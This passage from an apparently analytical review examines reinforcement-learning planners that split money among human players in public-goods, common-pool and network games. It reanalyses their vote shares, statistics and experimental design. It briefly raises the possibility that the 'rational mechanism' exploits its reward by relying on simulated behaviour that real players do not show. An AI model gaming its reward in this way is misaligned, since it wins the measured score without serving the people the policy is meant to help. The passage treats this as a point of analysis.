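These votes, from games with no initial inequality to correct, also account for most of HCRM's win over liberal egalitarian, the best rule written by people. In the four conditions with unequal endowments, HCRM received 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9%, which is practically a tie and close to the prediction from the virtual players.

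At 10, 2, 2, 2, people preferred liberal egalitarian, giving HCRM 43.5% of the vote, compared with 51.3% from the virtual players. This result is easy to miss because the paper's text pools the two most unequal conditions and reports 47.4% with "no reliable difference". The pooled figure combines a clear loss for HCRM in one condition (162 of 372 votes) with a slight lead in the other (172 of 332). The published $p$-value of 0.897 comes from a one-tailed test of whether HCRM won more than half the votes, so a value near 1 means that it won fewer than half. The preprint gives 0.19 for the same votes, which is about what a two-tailed test would produce.

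The uncertainty in the 43.5% depends on how much the members of a group vote alike. All four played the same two games, so if contributions collapsed in one of them, all four are likely to vote against it. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 49% if the 372 votes were independent, and from about 33% to 54% if each group always voted as one, since there would then be only 93 independent observations.

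Koster and colleagues allowed for this in their tests by randomly reversing the votes of whole groups, so a three-to-one result could become one-to-three but never two-to-two. For the pooled conditions, their corrected result is close to what independent votes would give, which suggests that the narrower interval is more accurate. HCRM probably did lose to its training rival among the most unequal groups, but 43.5% is the lowest of fifteen results, and the lowest of many results tends to fall below the true value.

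### Training on self-interested players instead

Recording thousands of human games is expensive, and a planner might do just as well with simulated players that pursue their own earnings. Koster and colleagues trained one this way and called it the rational mechanism. Each simulated player $i$ has a generosity $g_i$ and contributes

$$c_i = \frac{e_i}{1 + \exp(-g_i)},$$

which is half its endowment when $g_i = 0$. After each round, it adjusts its generosity in the direction that would have raised its own earnings, treating the other contributions as fixed:

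$$g_i^{t+1} = g_i^t + \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_i^t}\big(y_i^t + e_i - c_i^t\big).$$

The initial generosity and the learning rate $\alpha_i$ vary between players. These players know the payout rule exactly, whereas people have to discover it. They vote by the same human-derived formula as HCRM's virtual players, so the comparison tests whether it helps to imitate how people contribute. It does not show how a planner would perform without any human data.

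In elections with 736 new participants, HCRM won 57.2% of the votes. When endowments were unequal, the rational mechanism paid mostly the tail players and very little to the head player, who quickly stopped contributing. The tail players then lost the coins the policy was meant to bring them. Overall, groups earned less under the rational mechanism than under HCRM.

HCRM's lead varied a lot with the endowments. It won 66.7% of votes when the tail players had 6 coins and 64.5% when they had 8, but only 55.4% when they had 2 and 51.4% when they had 4. Its 156 votes out of 292 in those last two conditions, the most unequal, are hard to tell apart from a tie, although Koster and colleagues write that the rational mechanism's policy was unsuccessful even there. Perhaps the head player's first few contributions are enough to win over somebody who has 2 coins a round, even if no more follow. At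 equal endowments HCRM received 47.9% of votes, which is also not reliably different from a tie, so imitating people brought no visible benefit there.

Training on self-interested players produced a policy that drives away the richest player, possibly because the simulated players only consider small changes to their contributions. Suppose the planner returns nothing for the head player's first 4 coins and 1.2 coins for each one after that. A simulated head player that starts by giving 5 coins earns slightly more by giving slightly more, so it raises its contribution towards 10 coins, where it ends up with 7.2. It would have kept 10 by giving nothing, but it never tries that. Its 10 coins add 16 to the fund, so after returning 7.2 the planner can spend the other 8.8 on the tail players' votes.

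A person would probably notice the loss within a few rounds and stop giving. It is unclear whether the rational mechanism used this weakness, but a planner that did would be exploiting its reward, because it would gain simulated votes by relying on behaviour that real players don't show.

Simulated players may be good enough for training when the reward is different. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a planner on similar self-interested learners but rewarded it for the players' total earnings. In every training cycle, new simulated players learned for ten steps while the payout rule stayed fixed. The algorithm then changed the rule to raise earnings over the whole learning period. With people, the planner produced higher average earnings than an equal split, a random split and payouts proportional to either coins or shares of endowment, much as it had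 in simulation.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on HCRM. Balaguer and colleagues tested 236 groups with a single set of endowments, in the ratio 10 : 5 : 4 : 3, and discarded 39% of responses because they came from random replacements for people who had dropped out. But the difference in results makes sense, because total earnings rise only when players contribute, so a planner rewarded for total earnings gains nothing by driving the head player away. A planner rewarded with votes gains by giving the head player's coins to the other three while she keeps contributing, so its success depends on predicting when she will stop. The self-interested players seem to have been a poor guide to when a real head player would stop.

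### People as referees

In the fourth experiment, Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players to take the planner's place as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Their training took up to an hour and included a quiz and three ten-round games with virtual players. After each game, they learned how many votes they had received. Each referee then divided the fund for a new group, which also played under HCRM. HCRM won 62.4% of the votes according to the published paper and 63.3% according to the preprint. Unlike the earlier analyses, this one included votes from groups in which somebody had dropped out, but HCRM's share was similar in the 43 complete groups, at 62.2%.

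HCRM needs almost no time to decide, and players might prefer a faster referee because it raises their hourly pay. The researchers therefore used response times from a pilot study to delay its decisions. HCRM then took 40 seconds per decision, compared with 33 for the human referees, so speed can't explain its win.

The human referees' payouts depended less on what players gave than HCRM's did. The referees were more reluctant to leave a head player with very little, and they paid too little to tail players who gave most of their few coins. Unlike HCRM, they could remember earlier rounds and reward or punish players accordingly, but this didn't make up for the difference.

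Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong baseline because people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. But the referees had only three practice games, while HCRM had played millions, and they had to invent a policy while using an unfamiliar interface. The experiment also covered only the endowments 10, 4, 4 and 4. The researchers chose these partly because they had been difficult for HCRM on average, and rejected 10, 2, 2 and 2 because tail players with 2 coins have so few choices. The experiment shows that HCRM beats newcomers who decide round by round. In the earlier vote at the same endowments, however, HCRM won only 51.8% against liberal egalitarian, a simple formula from political philosophy that people also invented.

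### Majorities and minorities

A planner rewarded with votes can win them by serving three players at the expense of the fourth. Koster and colleagues call this danger the "tyranny of the majority" but argue that it is less severe in their game. They chose endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, so favouring the majority means helping those who started with less. For other uses, they suggest adding terms to the planner's objective that protect minorities, as laws do, though they did not train a planner with such terms.

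The reply depends on who the minority is. The head player in this game is rich and can defend herself by withholding her coins, as she did under the rational mechanism. Suppose instead that three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. The fourth player has only one vote in four, and withholding her coins would do little to protect her, because the fund is 51.2 coins if everyone gives everything and still 48 without her contribution.

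HCRM's training would give her some protection, though largely by accident. The reward counts every expected vote, including a fourth one that isn't needed for a majority. The voting formula also divides payouts by endowment, so a coin paid to her counts five times as much as one paid to any of the others. A planner that trained on absolute payouts, or that needed only three votes, would gain less by paying her. The planner treats the four seats equally, but this doesn't help her, because endowments are among its inputs and it can pay poor players less wherever they sit. Neither the training nor the live tests included a group like this one.

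### What the votes leave out

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name that Koster and colleagues gave their method, "Democratic AI". They regard the work as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and they argue that democracy requires not only finding the most popular policy but also leaders accountable to voters, organisations that speak for particular groups, and public argument. Public argument is the hardest of these to fit into the method, because people may change their preferences while they deliberate, whereas the planner's reward takes preferences as given. In the experiments, players saw one another's contributions and payouts, then voted without discussing either. Sætra and colleagues also worry that the label could make rule by technical experts look like rule by the people.

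Koster and colleagues had already ruled out "AI government". They present the planner as a tool for finding policies that people might like, and leave the decision to adopt one to elected representatives. That answers the worry about who governs, but a vote after twenty rounds of play is still not equivalent to a deliberated choice. In the 2025 survey, five of whose nine authors had also worked on HCRM, Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training on votes provides "only a limited version of democracy". They hope that language technology will help people reach agreement by discussion as well as by voting.

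Most of the other limits Tacchetti and colleagues list concern prediction. Models that imitate recorded play can't predict a jump from one stable pattern to another. Their example is the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people owned one. Contributions in a group could shift in the same way if enough players changed their minds about what the others would do. They also think someone could train an artificial player to disrupt such a planner. HCRM's live tests reveal little about this risk, because participants played under it for ten rounds before voting and had hardly any time to search for weaknesses. To begin training with fewer resources, the survey suggests starting with a policy that is optimal for rational players and then refining it with people. The rational mechanism's result at equal endowments gives this idea some support.

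Another concern in the survey is whether the people affected by a learned policy can understand it. In the questionnaire after the vote, participants rated HCRM as more "transparent and predictable" than both the rational mechanism and strict egalitarian. It is odd that HCRM was rated above strict egalitarian, because no rule is easier to predict than an equal split. Participants answered right after voting, so some may have given higher ratings to the mechanism they preferred.

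A more recent experiment by another group is relevant to HCRM's harsh treatment of low contributors. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), players could vote directly on the payouts, without a planner. Groups of five played 25 rounds, and each player received 10 units of money per round. In each round, players could vote to pay the doubled fund to those who had given at least the group's average, to those who had given no more than the average, or to everyone equally, or they could abstain. When voting was free, most players mainly voted to reward the higher contributors. Contributions rose over time and averaged 6.99 units, compared with 3.88 in groups with an equal split and no vote.

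In this experiment, people chose of their own accord to reward contributors, and rewarded them more steeply than a strictly proportional rule would. That fits HCRM's clear win at equal endowments, where its proportional rival either paid low contributors more than most voters liked or was too slow in getting them to contribute more. But the experiment is not a replication of HCRM, and because all players had equal endowments, it can't show whether people want payouts to correct for inequality.

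Salahshour and colleagues also varied the price of a vote. The abstention rate was 2.4% when voting was free, 26.7% when it cost 1 unit and 40.0% when it cost 3. At the highest price, abstainers earned more than active voters in the same group and round, so people had a reason to leave the voting to others. Participants in the HCRM experiments voted only once, and voting was free. If a method that uses votes as a reward kept asking busy people to vote, it might end up training the planner on the preferences of the minority who still answered.

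## Sharing a common pool: total earnings as the reward

If a planner's reward is the players' total earnings, the researchers can calculate it from the players' accounts without asking anyone to vote. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained such a planner for the common pool game in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 preprint. The pool starts full, at 200. The planner makes offers to the four players, and whatever they return grows by 40%.

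### How much the players can keep

Suppose that the planner offers the whole pool every round and that every player keeps the same fraction $k$ of the offer. A pool of size $R$ then becomes

$$R' = \min\big(200,\; 1.4\,(1-k)\,R\big).$$

A full pool stays full as long as $1.4(1-k) \ge 1$, so $k$ can be at most 2/7, or about 29%. At exactly 2/7, the group earns 57.1 a round and 2,286 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps 40%, the group earns 80 in the first round, but the pool shrinks by 16% a round and total earnings are only about 500. Keeping too little also reduces earnings, because the pool can't grow past 200. A group that keeps 20% of a full pool earns 40 a round, or 1,600 in total.

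In any single round, a player earns most by keeping everything. With a full pool and equal offers, each player receives 50. If three players keep 2/7 of their offers and the fourth keeps all 50, she earns 35.7 more than each of them. The pool then drops to 150, which lowers everyone's next offer from 50 to 37.5.

In the first three experiments, Koster and colleagues told players that their bonus depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, and that they should therefore play as if the game could end at any time. Money kept early was thus more likely to count towards a player's pay than money kept late, whereas the planner's reward weighted all 40 rounds equally.

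### Equal, mixed and proportional offers

The planner's competitors were three hand-written rules that differ in a single number, $w$. All of them start with equal offers. After that, player $i$ receives

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $R$ is the current pool and $c_i$ is what the player returned in the previous round. Offers are equal at $w = 1$ and proportional to returns at $w = 0$. The mixed rule has $w = 0.5$.

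A screenshot in the preprint by Koster and colleagues shows a round in which four players receive 50 units each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8, which the three rules would divide as follows.

| Returned | Next offer, equal | Next offer, mixed | Next offer, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

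Under the equal rule, a returned unit adds 1.4 to the pool, but only 0.35 comes back to the player who returned it. Under the proportional rule, she gets back all 1.4, provided the pool is below its maximum. In effect, each player then has a private account that grows by 40% a round, and nobody can benefit from what others return. The drawback is that a player who returns nothing in a single round gets no offer, so she has nothing to return in the next round and is permanently excluded.

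A full pool creates another problem, because players now compete for shares of a fixed 200. Suppose three players keep 20% of every offer and the fourth keeps 2/7, which would be sustainable if everyone did it. The pool stays full, but because the fourth player returns a smaller share of her offer than the others, her offer falls from 50 to less than 1 by round 40. Players can only return whole units, so she is excluded as well.

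### Training on virtual earnings

To train virtual players, Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games, 303 under hand-written rules and 234 under prototype planners. Each virtual player is a neural network with memory that receives the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool. It predicts what fraction of the offer a person would return, to roughly the nearest tenth.

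The researchers kept four versions of this network. They chose ones that gave a high surplus under the hand-written rules and a low surplus under random offers, which are not necessarily the versions that predict people best. As they describe it, a virtual player also always acts on the most probable tenth, so it would never do something that people do only occasionally, such as suddenly keeping everything.

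The planner receives the previous offers and returns and the current pool, and it too has a memory, unlike HCRM. It divides the pool into five parts, one for each player and one that stays where it is. Training adjusts the planner to raise

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\,(e_{i,t} - c_{i,t}),$$

the total that the four virtual players keep over 40 rounds. What players think of the planner has no place in this sum.

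### The first experiment

Koster and colleagues recruited 640 new participants for 160 groups and ran 40 groups under each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Pool lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Planner | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

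Koster and colleagues write that 65% of the planner's 40 games lasted and that "55% of these" ended with all four players, but the 55% probably refers to all 40 games. 55% of 40 is exactly 22, whereas 65% of 40 is 26, and no whole number of games is 55% of 26. If the figure does refer only to the games that lasted, about 14 of the planner's games ended with all four players, which is 35% of the total and not much better than the mixed rule.

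The low Gini coefficients of the equal and mixed rules don't count in their favour, because everyone earned little. The proportional rule came closest to the planner on surplus, but Koster and colleagues report that the planner's surplus was about 150% greater, which would make it two and a half times as large. Their rank-sum test compares every game under one mechanism with every game under the other. With 40 games on each side, the reported $z = 3.25$ means that the planner's group earned more in roughly 71% of these pairs. The planner didn't make the pool last significantly longer than the proportional rule did, but it kept more players active.

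This reward would give the planner no reason to prefer four active players to one if a lone player returned exactly 5/7 of the pool, because one player who gets the whole pool and keeps 2/7 earns the same 57.1 a round as four players who share it. Simulations in the preprint suggest that the planner's relatively equal allocations were a side effect of how its virtual players behave. A virtual player who is alone with the pool tends to return more than 5/7, so part of the growth is lost at the 200 limit. With four active players, the planner got them to return close to the ideal share.

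The planner's games with human players fit this account. Among games that lasted 40 rounds, those with a higher surplus tended to have a lower Gini coefficient ($r = -0.5$). Under the proportional rule, the correlation was positive ($r = 0.69$), so the surplus tended to be higher when fewer people shared it.

### Finding out what the planner does

Koster and colleagues first compared the planner's offers with the size of the pool and found that offers were more equal when the pool was fuller. A planner that simply rewards returns could produce the same pattern, because a pool is usually full when everyone has been returning a lot, and everyone would then receive similar offers.

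They therefore gave the planner false readings of the pool size in games with virtual players, multiplying the true value by factors from 0.1 to 6. At a tenth of the true value, its offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule, and they became more equal as the reading went up. The planner was thus responding to the pool size itself. The highest readings are less informative because they can exceed 200, a pool size that never occurs in the game or in training.

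Koster and colleagues defined an exclusion as an offer below 1 to a player who had received at least 1 in the previous round. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing is excluded permanently. The planner also excluded players often, but it usually brought them back after one to five rounds with a fairly generous offer. The researchers compare this to strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that punish defection quickly and soon resume cooperation.

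They also ran regressions that relate a player's offer in round $t$ to what the player returned in each round from $t-4$ to $t+4$. For the proportional rule, only the return in round $t-1$ matters, as the formula requires. For the planner, the strongest relationship was with the return in round $t$, which comes after the offer. Koster and colleagues conclude that the planner coaxes players into returning more by making generous offers. The regressions are weak support for this, because nobody can return more than she receives. Even if players always returned 70% of what they received, larger offers would go with larger returns in the same round. The generous offers after an exclusion are better evidence of coaxing, although they don't show that smaller ones would have failed.

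A version of the planner without memory performed almost as well, so most of the policy must depend on the last round and the current pool, which is little enough information to fit in a short formula.

### A rule with one adjustable number

Koster and colleagues wrote such a formula by letting $w$ in the hand-written rules depend on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^k.$$

They tried about a hundred exponents with virtual players, and $k = 22$ gave the highest surplus. The resulting rule, which they call the interpolating baseline, splits a full pool equally, but $w$ drops to 0.32 at a pool of 190, to 0.10 at 180 and to 0.002 at 150. Below about 170, the rule is nearly identical to the proportional rule.

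This effectively suspends a player who returned nothing. Her next offer is 15.4 if the pool is at 190, 4.4 at 180 and 0.07 at 150. The pool has to reach about 169 before she gets a whole unit and can return anything. In the round from the screenshot, where the pool fell to 58.8, the two players who returned nothing would have to wait for the other two to rebuild it, which would take ten rounds if they returned 80% of their offers and five if they returned 90%. According to Koster and colleagues, lower exponents did worse because excluded players came back while the pool was still small and received offers too small for them to take part properly.

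The second experiment compared the planner, the interpolating rule and the proportional rule, with 40 new groups for each. The planner and the interpolating rule both produced a higher surplus than the proportional rule. Their surpluses didn't differ significantly from each other, although the planner was a neural network trained to maximise surplus and the interpolating rule was a formula with one fitted number. Earnings were also more equal under the interpolating rule than under the planner, with a lower Gini coefficient in about 74% of pairs of games by the same conversion as before.

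The researchers relied partly on the planner to find this formula. They got the idea that equality should depend on the pool by analysing the planner, and they chose the exponent using the same virtual players they had used to train it. Still, anyone can check what the formula will do before using it.

### Higher earnings, lower ratings

For the third experiment, Koster and colleagues retrained both the virtual players and the planner on all 990 games they had collected, which now included games people had played under the first planner and the interpolating rule. They ran 80 groups under the retrained planner and 80 under the interpolating rule.

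The planner's groups earned more ($z = 2.35$, corresponding to 61% of pairs), but the interpolating rule's groups were more equal ($z = 5.64$, corresponding to 76%). Afterwards, players agreed or disagreed with eight statements about the pool's "manager", the instructions' term for the planner or rule. They rated the interpolating rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again. Koster and colleagues write that players "unequivocally preferred" it.

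Each player had met only one manager, so nobody chose between the two. Voters in the HCRM experiments had played under both mechanisms, which makes their preferences easier to interpret. Even so, the planner achieved its objective of raising total earnings but left its players less content than a simple formula did, judging by their ratings on several questions.

Total earnings did rise, with real people playing for real money, so this is not reward exploitation in the strict sense. But players cared about things that the total leaves out. Suppose four players earn 500 each, 2,000 in all. If they earned 1,000, 450, 400 and 350 instead, the total would rise to 2,200 and the planner's reward would rise with it, but three of the four would be worse off. The Gini coefficient of these unequal earnings is 0.23, about what the first planner produced.

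Inequality is therefore one likely reason for the lower ratings, and the planner's choice of whom to exclude is another. The preprint shows that both planners sometimes excluded players who had returned sizeable amounts in the previous round. Under the interpolating rule, a player who returns at least one unit gets at least one unit back whenever the pool holds 4 or more. She can therefore tell how to avoid exclusion, whereas under the planner she might return much of her offer and get nothing, without knowing why.

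The instructions may also have influenced the ratings. Koster and colleagues told players under the interpolating rule that the manager would give to everyone when the field was full of "flowers", the units of the pool, and favour those who had returned the most when flowers were scarce. They told players under the planner only that it aimed to make offers "in such a way that all players make the maximum amount of money possible". This difference very likely affected how easy players found the policy to understand. It could also have affected how fair they judged it to be, since people may accept being excluded more readily if they know why.

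The description of the planner's aim wasn't quite accurate either, because the planner maximises total earnings, and a higher total can leave some players with less. A player who believed that the manager wanted everyone to earn as much as possible, and who then received nothing for three rounds, had good reason to call it unfair. An experiment could separate these influences by running the interpolating rule with only a statement of its aim, or by giving players a rough description of how the planner treats full and empty pools, but Koster and colleagues did neither. The ratings of the proportional rule in the second experiment could also help, because players received a full explanation of that rule but it produced a lot of inequality. The article doesn't use the ratings for this purpose.

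Part of the explanation gap is still real. Koster and colleagues could describe the interpolating rule in three sentences because it is simple, but nobody has an equally complete description of the planner. People may prefer rules they can understand, but a reward that depends only on coins does not reward the planner for learning one.

The dissatisfaction with inequality would be easier to address by changing the reward. In simulations with virtual players, Koster and colleagues added a penalty for a high Gini coefficient to the retrained planner's objective. As they increased the weight of the penalty, earnings became more equal and the surplus fell. The planner that people played with had a penalty weight of zero. The simulations don't show which weight people would choose, and the researchers tested none of the other planners with live players. Votes or ratings would be a natural way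 to set the weight.

### New groups, longer play and other pools

All four experiments used new participants, and the results roughly matched the predictions from simulations with virtual players. Koster and colleagues plotted the human games over the simulated ones for surplus, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted, and described the overlap as "striking". They add that researchers could in theory use their model of human play to evaluate any new mechanism.

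The interpolating rule provides the best support for that claim, because the first virtual players were trained without any recordings of people playing under it and still predicted that it would match the planner. But the rule always mixes equal and proportional offers, and the recordings contained many such mixtures, so only the way the mixture changes with the pool was new. A mechanism that offered players a bonus for ten good rounds in a row, for example, would be a much harder test. The participants also all came from the UK and the US through a single recruitment website, and the researchers collected no demographic data, so they can't tell whether the planner works better for some groups than for others.

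It is uncertain whether retraining on 990 games improved the planner. The first planner only tied with the interpolating rule and the retrained one beat it, but the third experiment had twice as many groups per mechanism. If the retrained planner had shown the same advantage with 40 groups per mechanism, $z$ would have been about 1.7, which is also not significant by the usual standard. No experiment with people compared the two planners directly.

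The fourth experiment is the most useful for judging whether players can learn to exploit the planner. Eighty groups each played three games in a row with the same members. Half the groups played under the retrained planner and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Payment now covered the whole game, which removed the extra weight on early rounds.

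The planner's advantage grew as players gained experience. Groups under the planner earned more than groups under the proportional rule in about 64% of pairs in the first game, 82% in the second and 89% in the third. Surplus rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. If it was easy to profit by cheating the planner, some players should have discovered how over some 80 rounds, others should have copied them, and surplus would probably have dropped.

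However, the fourth experiment included the proportional rule but not the interpolating rule, a simple formula that had done better than the proportional rule in the second experiment and had come close to the retrained planner in the third. It is therefore unknown whether players would also have learned to earn more under the interpolating rule. Players' ratings might have changed with experience too, but Koster and colleagues used the questionnaire only in the second and third experiments.

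The instructions for the proportional rule may have made the rule look worse. Players read that the pool lasts if everyone keeps 29%, which should help, but also that a player who takes more may earn more than the others. Some could have taken the second point as advice. Under the proportional rule, it is poor advice for players who expect many more rounds, because taking more now reduces their own next offer.

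Other versions of this planner's game have been studied only in simulation. When Koster and colleagues let simulated games run for up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the first planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. The first planner's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 251 rounds. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) studies the problem in networks of overlapping pools, also using only simulated players.

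Koster and colleagues also varied the maximum size of the pool and its growth factor, although both networks had trained with only one value of each. With a larger pool or faster growth, the planner's surplus rose and inequality fell. With a smaller pool or slower growth, all mechanisms did worse, by about the same amount. The researchers note that these results also depend on how well the virtual players generalise. For example, if returns grew by only 20%, a group could keep no more than a sixth of each offer without shrinking the pool. None of the recorded players faced that choice, so the simulation can't show whether real players would accept keeping so little.

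## Planners that work through a network of players

The planners described so far controlled money that four players shared. On a network, players interact only with their neighbours, and a planner can change who those neighbours are or how each neighbourhood divides its resources. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that recommends links and tested it on people. Oin and colleagues trained a planner that divides resources among simulated players.

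### Recommending links

In the game used by McKee and colleagues, 16 people play 15 rounds for real money without knowing when the game will end. Each round, a player either cooperates with all her neighbours or defects on all of them. Cooperating costs her 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.1. A player with $d$ neighbours, of whom $k$ cooperate, earns $0.1k - 0.05d$ if she cooperates and $0.1k$ if she defects. If she has ten neighbours and all of them cooperate, she earns 0.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Extra links raise both what a group can earn and the cost of cooperating.

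After each round, the planner receives the network and everyone's latest choice, then recommends making some links and breaking others. Players can accept or reject each recommendation. The planner is a graph neural network, which takes the links between players as part of its input. It has no memory of earlier rounds. Its reward combines the players' capital with a measure of the quality of its recommendations.

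The simulated players used in training were much simpler than the neural networks in the earlier studies. From the second round on, player $i$ cooperates with probability

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_s + \beta_2 x_n + \beta_3 x_r + \theta_i)}},$$

where $x_s$ is the number of neighbours, $x_n$ the number who cooperate, $x_r$ the share who cooperate and $\theta_i$ the player's own disposition. Four fixed probabilities determine whether a player accepts a recommendation, depending on whether it would make or break a link and whether the other person last cooperated. McKee and colleagues fitted these numbers to 560 people who had played without the learned planner. They then trained 30 copies of the planner for up to 50 million simulated rounds each, found that the copies learned similar policies, and chose one for the live test.

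Earnings don't appear in the formula, so a simulated defector responds only to changes in its neighbourhood and can't be deterred by earning less. The capital part of the reward also favours keeping defectors connected to cooperators. A link between two cooperators adds 0.1 per round to the group's earnings, a link between a cooperator and a defector adds 0.05, and a link between two defectors adds nothing. The simulation and the reward therefore both favoured a lenient policy before the planner interacted with any people.

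### Cooperation with and without the planner

McKee and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives. One left the network fixed, and another recommended changing a random 30% of all possible links each round. The third, cooperative clustering, first separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to each other, with a few random changes. Cooperation initially averaged 69.5% across the four conditions.

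| Condition | Participants | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 176 | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 | 13 | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | 176 | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 208 | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose over the game only under the learned planner, and the differences from the other three conditions were far too large to be due to chance. Groups under the planner also had high capital and little inequality.

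The result for cooperative clustering is surprisingly low. The rule is based on *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), which reports experiments with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Some networks included simple bots, and when the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Cooperation fell in the version that McKee and colleagues tested. The games and starting rates differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the learned planner has beaten only a central rule based on the bots' strategy, not the bots themselves.

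### Keeping defectors among cooperators

The learned planner recommended 99% of the possible new links between cooperators. It never recommended a new link between two defectors, and it recommended breaking nearly all the existing ones. Between cooperators and defectors, it recommended making 58% of the possible new links and breaking 50% of the existing ones. It became stricter over time, and the average defector went from receiving 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with cooperators in the first four rounds to 0.9 in the last four.

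Defectors therefore ended up with few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators. Cooperators had many neighbours of both kinds and made up 96.7% of the network's densely connected core. Under cooperative clustering, by contrast, defectors lose their links to cooperators but keep their links to each other. They earn less, which is supposed to persuade them to cooperate, but they also have fewer cooperators to imitate.

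Isolation can also shut out defectors who later try to cooperate. In *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011), an experiment without a planner, cooperators formed a closed core. Early defectors who later tried to cooperate often couldn't join because many cooperators were already locked into links with each other. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado used simulations with two learning agents to study ostracism, in which an agent links to cooperators and cuts off defectors. They found that ostracism reinforced existing cooperation but could not produce it alone.

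McKee and colleagues report that defectors under their planner never earned less on average than cooperators. They conclude that short-term earnings can only partly explain why people cooperated, and suggest that fairness and conformity also mattered. That seems right for a single round, but cooperating might earn more over several rounds. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.4. If she cooperated, she would earn only 0.2 at first, but the planner would then recommend links to nearly all other cooperators, and with twelve as neighbours she would earn 0.6 per round. The average for defectors also includes people who earn a lot for one round because they have just defected against many neighbours, so it may hide low earnings among those who defect for longer.

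A player could exploit the planner's lack of memory. Suppose she has twelve cooperating neighbours and defects, which earns her 1.2. If the planner then gets half of her links removed, she can cooperate with the remaining six, which earns her 0.3 and leads the planner to recommend restoring the lost links. She makes 1.5 over the two rounds, compared with 1.2 for cooperating in both. Her neighbours could stop this by refusing to reconnect, but the simulated players' formula gives them no way to hold an earlier defection against her. McKee and colleagues don't report such behaviour, but players had little time to discover it because each group played only one game. The test of the four-player common pool planner was harder, because its groups played three games in a row.

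### A simple rule that worked as well

McKee and colleagues tested their account of the learned planner's policy by building a new "encouragement" planner from it. For each pair of players, the new planner uses only their latest choices and the round number. For example, the probability that it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector is 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups with 224 people in total, cooperation rose about as much under this planner as under the learned one.

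Both planners also produced networks with many links, but two further experiments suggest that many links alone do not raise cooperation. In the first, 12 groups played under a planner that produced about as many links as the learned one but ignored players' choices, and cooperation declined. In the second, 13 groups played under a planner that added as many links as possible, and cooperation fell even faster than in the fixed networks. This could happen because cooperating with all 15 other players costs 0.75 a round.

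The encouragement planner is the best evidence that the treatment of defectors caused the result. It doesn't show which part of that treatment mattered, because its rule combines early leniency, later strictness and removing links between defectors.

### Many overlapping pools

Oin and colleagues kept the links fixed and gave their planner control over resources. Their standard network has 50 agents with four neighbours each on average. Every agent is the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours, so an agent with $d$ neighbours belongs to $d+1$ pools. A cooperator with resources $R_i$ contributes

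$$e_i = d_i + 1 + 0.5\,\max\{0,\; R_i - (d_i+1)\},$$

split equally among its pools, and a defector contributes nothing. Each pool grows by 50%, up to a limit that depends on how many of its members cooperate. The planner then divides each pool among its members. Agents also use up some resources every round, and those with less than $d_i+1$ can't cooperate.

Agents decide by comparing themselves with others. Let $r_i$ be what agent $i$ received from the pools minus what it contributed. It picks a random neighbour $j$ and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

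$$P(i \text{ copies } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(r_i - r_j)/\kappa}}.$$

This is the Fermi rule, which applies the same logistic curve that turned scores into votes to earnings. Oin and colleagues set $\kappa = 1$, so agent $i$ copies a neighbour who earned 3 more than it did about 95% of the time. A larger $\kappa$ makes copying depend less on earnings.

In this game, the differences are usually large enough to make copying almost certain. For example, a cooperator that starts with 20 and has four neighbours contributes 12.5. When pools are split equally, a defector in the same pools receives just as much but contributes nothing, so it ends up 12.5 ahead, and any cooperator that compares itself with the defector will almost certainly copy it. Cooperation and resources therefore fell to almost zero under equal division.

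When pools pay out in proportion to contributions, the same cooperator gets back 18.75 and defectors get nothing, so defectors have an incentive to copy cooperators. But a defector that starts with 20 uses up so much each round that after four rounds it has too little left to cooperate. Under this rule, cooperation stayed at about 50% and the Gini coefficient was about 0.65.

### What the resource planner learned

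The planner's reward after each round is proportional to the agents' average resources. It includes neither cooperation nor equality. In tests of 200 rounds on networks with a few highly connected hubs, the planner raised cooperation to almost 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

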